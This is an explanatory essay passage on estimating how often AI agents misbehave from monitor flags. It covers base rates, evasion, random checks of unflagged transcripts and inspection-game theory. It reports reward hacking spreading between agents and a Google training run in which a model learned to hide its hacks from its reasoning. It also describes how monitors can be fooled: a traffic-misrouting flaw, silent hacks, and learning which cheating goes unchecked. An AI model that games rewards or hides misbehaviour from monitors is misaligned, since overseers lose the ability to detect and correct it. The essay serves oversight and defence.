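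Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. Some of the experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) placed 256 agents in a network where they could see their neighbors' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. About 93% of our monitor's flags on agents with a cheating neighbor would be correct, but only about 26% of its flags on the rest would be.

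The overall cheating rate in such a network would be a poor estimate of the rate in either group. Once reviewers confirm that one agent cheated, they should take flags on its neighbors much more seriously. They should also review the neighbors' unflagged transcripts, because about 11% of those would still contain cheating, compared with 0.3% for other agents.

Agents that copy each other also make the base rate of misbehavior harder to measure. If one agent's cheating leads 20 others to cheat, their transcripts contain 21 cases but only one independent event. A week without that first case might show almost no cheating. The usual confidence intervals assume independent cases, so they would be much too narrow here.

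Estimating a separate base rate for each combination of model, task and instructions would help, but the groups soon become too small. Suppose reviewers read 200 random transcripts from one group and find a single case of misbehavior. The true base rate could be between about 0.01% and 2.8%, which would put our monitor's precision in that group between 0.2% and about a third. Pooling the groups gives a more precise figure, but for a mixture of very different work. Where groups clearly differ, as Vaid's did, a rough figure for the group a reviewer is looking at is more useful.

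### What outsiders can calculate

Transluce and Gray Swan published rates of misbehavior. AI companies publish much less about the monitors they use on their own agents, even though these agents may help train models or study their safety. When GovAI analyzed this kind of offline monitoring, its researchers knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had released any information about their own.

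OpenAI described its monitor for internal coding agents in March 2026. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the agents' actions and reasoning after each session and sends suspicious cases to people. OpenAI has compared the monitor's flags with flags raised by its employees, while Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge from these reports how well either company's monitoring works overall.

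A monitor's detection rate, even a high one, doesn't measure how many attacks are missed at other steps. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' work and its monitor flags 80% of synthetic attacks. If a second filter keeps 80% of those flags and human reviewers recognize 90% of the attacks they see, the company catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 52%, of all attacks. An outsider who knew only the monitor's detection rate would think the company misses 20% of attacks, when it misses about 48%.

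GovAI recommends that companies report the missing figures: the share of agents' work that they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also wants companies to report how long detection takes, and to make synthetic attacks resemble those a real misaligned model might attempt. Otherwise a company could report an excellent detection rate for attacks that are clumsier than any a capable agent would carry out.

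With these figures, outsiders could estimate the sensitivity of a company's monitors to synthetic attacks. They still couldn't calculate precision, because none of the figures concerns false alarms. The company would also have to report how many flags on real work its reviewers examined and how many they upheld. Reviewers' mistakes would affect the resulting estimate of precision, but it would describe real traffic rather than attacks the company wrote.

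Sensitivity, precision and the number of flags would be enough to estimate how many cases a monitor missed and, given the number of transcripts, the base rate of misbehavior. Suppose a company monitors a million transcripts and reviewers correctly uphold 1,000 of the 5,000 flags they receive, a precision of 20%. If the whole process catches 60% of misbehavior, the transcripts contain about 1,667 cases, so the base rate is 0.17% and about 667 cases went unnoticed. If it catches only 30%, there are about 3,333 cases, of which 2,333 went unnoticed. Reviewers would see the same flags either way, so an outsider needs a credible estimate of sensitivity as well as a count of confirmed cases.

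Some weaknesses are hard to find even in complete published figures. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat some of its internal monitors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one flaw this work found. Changing a single setting could put an agent's traffic in the wrong category, which made a monitor much less likely to read it. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A test that sent synthetic attacks straight to the monitor would also have missed it, because the monitor itself was working properly.

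Charnock and colleagues recommend that AI companies give independent evaluators continuous access to their systems, staff and records, similar to what employees doing the same kind of work have, and that the evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators. With access to agents' logs, the evaluators could read a random sample of the transcripts that no monitor flagged, which nobody outside the companies can do now.

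## When misbehavior changes: what a rise or fall in flags can mean

Suppose a company's monitor flags 6.6% of transcripts one month and 13% the next. Misbehavior may have become more common, or the agents may have started doing innocent work that looks suspicious. If flags fall, the agents may be behaving better or hiding more of their misbehavior.

The first row of the table shows the example monitor from the earlier sections, which has a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5%, at a base rate of 2%. Each other row changes one of these three numbers.

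| | Transcripts flagged | Precision | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6.6% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Misbehavior rises to 10% | 13.0% | 65% | 1.7% |
| False-positive rate doubles to 10% | 11.5% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Evasion cuts sensitivity to 40% | 5.7% | 14% | 1.3% |
| Misbehavior falls to 1% | 5.8% | 15% | 0.2% |

When misbehavior becomes five times as common, flags only double, because most of the original flags were false alarms and the number of false alarms hardly changes. Each flag is then more likely to be correct, but each unflagged transcript is also more likely to contain misbehavior that the monitor missed.

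Flags rise almost as much when the false-positive rate doubles. This could happen if the company starts using agents for security testing, which adds harmless work that looks like misbehavior. Reviewers should then trust each flag less, although the monitor misses no more misbehavior than before.

Evasion and a real improvement in behavior look almost the same to someone who sees only flags. In both cases, the number of flags falls slightly and about one flag in seven is correct. But among 100,000 transcripts, evasion leaves 1,200 that contain misbehavior unflagged, compared with 150 after the improvement.

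The number of flags can stay constant even when misbehavior becomes much more common. If the base rate doubled to 4% while evasion cut sensitivity to 45%, the monitor would still flag 6.6% of transcripts, and its precision would be 27% instead of 26%. But the share of unflagged transcripts that contain misbehavior would rise from 0.3% to 2.4%.

### What reviewing the flags can settle

Reviewers can tell a rise in misbehavior from a rise in false alarms by checking a few flags. If they read 20 flags chosen at random, they should find about 13 correct ones when misbehavior has risen to 10%, but only about three when the false-positive rate has doubled. If they conclude that misbehavior has risen whenever at least eight of the 20 are correct, they will be wrong less than 1% of the time in either situation. They need to choose the flags at random because the highest-scoring flags are more likely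 than the rest to be correct.

Multiplying precision by the number of flags gives the number of correct flags, which is more informative than the total number of flags. Among 100,000 transcripts, the monitor raises 1,700 correct flags at the starting point and 8,500 when misbehavior rises to 10%. If the false-positive rate doubles instead, the number of correct flags stays at 1,700.

A better monitor can also increase the number of correct flags, but only until it catches every case. Raising sensitivity from 85% to 100% would increase correct flags from 1,700 to 2,000, so an increase to 8,500 must mean that there is much more misbehavior. But if the monitor had been catching only 40% of cases, a perfect replacement would catch two and a half times as many without any change in the agents.

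A company that reviewed every flag perfectly would still not know whether misbehavior had fallen or AI systems had become better at evading the monitor. The number of correct flags is similar in both cases. The monitor raises 800 if evasion cuts its sensitivity to 40%, and 850 if misbehavior falls to 1%.

### Random checks of unflagged work

To tell evasion from improvement, someone has to read transcripts that the monitor didn't flag. This needs a separate procedure, because in the offline monitoring that GovAI describes, human reviewers examine only flagged activity.

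A random sample of 500 unflagged transcripts would contain, on average, about six with misbehavior in the evasion case, and fewer than one if misbehavior had fallen to 1%. If the company concluded that there was evasion whenever readers found three or more, it would be wrong about 5% of the time in each case. At five minutes per transcript, one person could read the sample in about a week.

A smaller sample could still reveal a problem, but finding nothing would be weaker evidence that there isn't one. Even if AI systems were evading the monitor, a sample of 100 unflagged transcripts would contain no misbehavior about 28% of the time.

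The company can combine the sample with its reviews of flags to estimate the base rate:

base rate = flag rate × precision + (1 − flag rate) × missed share

In the evasion case, this is 5.7% × 14% + 94.3% × 1.3%, or about 2%. The flagged misbehaving transcripts make up 0.8% of all transcripts, so the monitor's sensitivity is 0.8/2, or 40%. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen estimate, this calculation doesn't require the company to know the monitor's error rates in advance.

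A sample of this size gives only a rough estimate. If readers found six cases in 500, the true missed share could be from about 0.4% to 2.6%. The base rate could then be from 1.2% to 3.2%, and the monitor's sensitivity from 25% to 66%. These ranges show that the monitor has become much worse, but not by how much.

The sample must be larger when misbehavior is rarer. If the base rate had started at 0.1% instead of 2%, the company would need to read about 10,000 unflagged transcripts to distinguish the same loss of sensitivity from a halving of misbehavior. That would take one person about five months.

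Sampling more heavily from risky work can reduce the number of unflagged transcripts the company has to read. In an earlier example, coding made up a fifth of a company's traffic but contained 96% of the misbehavior. If evasion cut the monitor's sensitivity to 40% there, 100 unflagged coding transcripts would be as informative as 500 from all traffic. But a sample taken only from coding wouldn't reveal evasion in other work, so the company should also read some transcripts from the rest of its traffic. When it combines the results, it has to weight each group by its share of the traffic, or it will greatly overestimate how much misbehavior the monitor misses.

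These sample sizes depend on readers recognizing misbehavior when they see it. If they recognized only half of the cases, a sample of 500 would reveal the evasion about 62% of the time instead of 95%. If the evasion fooled both the monitor and the readers, it would look the same as a real improvement in behavior.

A reader is more likely to share the monitor's mistakes if both rely on the agent's own explanation. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that an agent's stated reasoning had misled one of its offline monitors. Readers could therefore judge the agent's actions first, then read its reasoning and judge again. They still need to read the reasoning because it sometimes contains the only evidence of sandbagging.

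### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Training can produce evasion even when nobody intends it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. They use the case to explain why Google doesn't penalize its models' reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of training Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model. Google measured three changes between the beginning and end of the run:

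- Words associated with reward hacking appeared 61% less often.
- Features of solutions associated with reward hacking appeared 26% more often.
- The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages have different denominators. The 61% is a fall in how often certain words appeared, relative to their initial frequency. The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of reward hacks, not of all the model's solutions. To calculate how common silent hacking was among all solutions, we would also need to know what share of solutions were hacks.

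We can still compare the beginning with the end if we assume that the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the beginning, the model discussed 89 and did not mention 11. At the end there would be 126 hacks, of which it would have discussed 80 and not mentioned 46. Unmentioned hacks would therefore have become about four times as common, while discussed hacks would have fallen by about 10%.

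Someone who read the 61% as a fall in the number of openly discussed hacks would reach the opposite conclusion. Those hacks would drop from 89 to 35. Since they made up 63.6% of all hacks at the end, the total would be 54, and hacking would seem to have fallen by almost half.

A monitor that caught every openly discussed hack and no silent ones would have had a sensitivity of 89% at the beginning and 64% at the end. Its correct flags would have fallen by 10% while hacking rose by 26%. If the developer judged the training by the number of correct flags, the penalty would appear to have worked.

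In a comparable run that Google examined with the model's thoughts hidden, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that pressure on the written reasoning caused the model's silence about hacking, though it comes from small-scale training and other models may respond differently. The evidence that hacking itself increased is weaker, because features associated with hacking aren't proof of a hack.

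Models may also differ in how easily they can hide things in their reasoning. Cheng says Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write there. Cheng also says nobody knew how good Gemini 3.1 Pro was at this when it came out, because the relevant test didn't exist yet. A monitor that works well on one company's models may therefore be easier for another company's models to evade.

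Anthropic had to consider the same danger when it paused some of its riskier training tasks for several weeks in 2026. It built a classifier to monitor those tasks, and modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

### The inspection game

Changes in misbehavior can cause changes in monitoring, and vice versa, although we have treated them as separate so far. Game theorists study this interaction in the inspection game, where one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check.

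Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, describe the standard inspection game. A violator gains from breaking the rule but faces a larger penalty if the inspector checks. The inspector loses something with every check but gets a reward for catching a violation. If the inspector always checked, nobody would break the rule and the checks would be wasted. But without any checks everyone would break it, which would make checking worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, each with a certain probability.

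To find these probabilities, we look for the point where neither player could do better by changing. Inspectors are indifferent when the expected reward from a check equals its cost, and violators are indifferent when the expected penalty equals their gain:

violation rate = cost of a check / reward for catching a violation

inspection rate = gain from a violation / penalty

Suppose an inspector loses 1 by checking and gains 5 by catching a violation, while a violator gains 4 and faces a penalty of 10 if caught. Violations then occur 20% of the time (1/5), and inspectors check 40% of the time (4/10). At those rates, a check brings an average reward of 1 (20% of 5), equal to what the inspector loses by checking, and a violation brings an average penalty of 4 (40% of 10), equal to what the violator gains.

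| | Violation rate | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 40% |
| The penalty doubles to 20 | 20% | 20% |
| The cost of a check halves to 0.5 | 10% | 40% |
| Each check catches only half of violations | 40% | 80% |

Doubling the penalty doesn't reduce violations. It makes people more reluctant to break the rule, so inspectors check less often, until breaking the rule is as attractive as before. Violations fall only if checks become cheaper or more rewarding for the inspector.

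This result depends on who benefits from the penalty. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a version in which inspectors keep the fine. A larger fine then makes checking more worthwhile, so it reduces violations as well as inspections. A developer who penalizes an agent during training receives nothing comparable, so the standard version seems closer to AI monitoring.

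Kolokoltsov and colleagues also allow for checks that miss violations. The last row of the table adds this to the standard version and shows that evasion can increase misbehavior as well as hide it. When checks catch only half of violations, the expected reward for inspectors and the expected penalty for violators both fall by half, so the rates of checking and violation both double. If checks caught less than 40% of violations, the average penalty would be below 4 even if inspectors checked everyone, so breaking the rule would always be the better choice.

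Inspectors can do better by announcing a strategy in advance and sticking to it, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. In the original example, an inspector who reliably checked 41% of cases would make the average penalty 4.1, slightly more than the gain of 4, so a rational violator would stop. But the inspector would then find nothing, and would be tempted to check less to save the cost of inspections.

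A developer can commit to random checks of unflagged work by fixing the sample size in advance and having software choose the sample. The size should stay the same even if readers find nothing for months. Otherwise the developer would reduce the checks whenever misbehavior seemed rare, and it can also seem rare when AI systems are evading the monitor.

Avenhaus and colleagues treat inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data. In their solution, as Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe it, the inspector sets a false-positive rate, the violator picks the method that is hardest to detect, and the inspector chooses the test that works best against that method. Suppose one monitor catches 95% of crude sabotage but only 20% of subtle sabotage, while another catches 60% of each, with the same false-positive rate. If most sabotage is crude, the first monitor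 has the higher average sensitivity. But if the agents can choose how to sabotage their work, the developer should prefer the second, because the first would catch only 20% of sabotage by agents that chose to be subtle.

### Does the game apply to trained systems?

The standard inspection game assumes that both players work out what is best for them. An AI agent might do something like this during a task if it knows about the monitor and reasons about the risk of being caught. But training can change how often a model misbehaves even if the model never reasons this way, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score.

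Parts of the theory don't depend on deliberate choice. Ishikawa and Fontanari replace rational players with large groups of citizens and inspectors who copy others who did better. The violation and inspection rates then cycle instead of settling, but they still average 20% and 40% over a full cycle. When checks are rare, violations spread. Once more than 20% of citizens break the rule, inspectors do better by checking, so more of them check, and violations fall until inspectors no longer benefit from checking. As in the standard game, a larger penalty would lower the average inspection rate but not the average violation rate.

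Penalties matter again in small groups, where chance can eliminate one strategy for good. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, crime usually ended when penalties were either very high or only slightly larger than the gain from crime, but it often took over when penalties were moderate. These results depend on details of how people copy one another, so they don't give developers a sound basis for choosing a penalty in training.

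One of their results does suggest a danger for developers. When there are very few inspectors compared with citizens, crime that starts out rare tends to take over completely. Inspectors find too little crime for checking to be worthwhile, so they stop. Because they change their behavior by copying one another, none starts again once all have stopped. A developer could easily cut its checks for the same reason, and notice too late that misbehavior has increased. A permanent takeover is unlikely, though, because a developer can start checking again at any time.

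Inspectors in the game can't change the gain from a crime, but developers control more of the incentives in training. They choose the tasks and write the tests, so they can often remove the gain from cheating. If a model can't pass a coding task's tests by cheating, it gains nothing from trying, and training won't reinforce the attempt even without a monitor.

The game also gives citizens only two options, whereas a model can learn to misbehave in a way the monitor misses. Suppose a reward hack gains 4 points in training, the penalty is 10, and the developer checks half of all runs with a monitor that catches 90% of openly discussed hacks and 30% of silent ones. An open hack incurs an average penalty of 4.5 points, for a net loss of 0.5. A silent hack incurs only 1.5, for a net gain of 2.5. Training would push the model from open hacking toward silent hacking, much as in Google's accidental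 experiment. This can happen without the model intending it, as long as some attempts happen to be silent and score better.

A comment on the forum post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* compares catching reward hacks to ordinary policing. The commenter argues that if developers investigate, set traps in tasks where models have cheated before and keep adapting, a model won't know where it could get away with cheating, and so won't cheat there either. The danger is that a model learns through reinforcement on which tasks cheating goes unpunished. Developers therefore have good reason to choose at random which runs to check, because if they never checked a certain type of task, training would reward cheating on it every time.

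Random checks don't solve the problem of silent hacks, though, because a model that can't learn which runs the developer will check can still learn which kinds of cheating the checks miss. In the example with silent hacks, checking every run instead of half would reduce the net gain from 2.5 to 1, so training would still reinforce silent hacking. Even if the monitor checked every run, it would have to catch more than 40% of silent hacks before training discouraged them.

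Once training ends, flags no longer affect the model unless the developer uses them to retrain it or the model learns about them in some other way. A deployed model's tendency to misbehave therefore won't rise and fall with the inspection rate as it does in the game. It is more likely to change suddenly, when the company releases a new version or gives its agents different work. Those are the best times to read an extra sample of unflagged transcripts.

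The developer should also avoid training directly against what the random sample finds, or the sample will gradually lose its value as an independent check. The developer can still use the findings to fix faulty tasks and tests, which removes the reward even for cheating that no one would have noticed.
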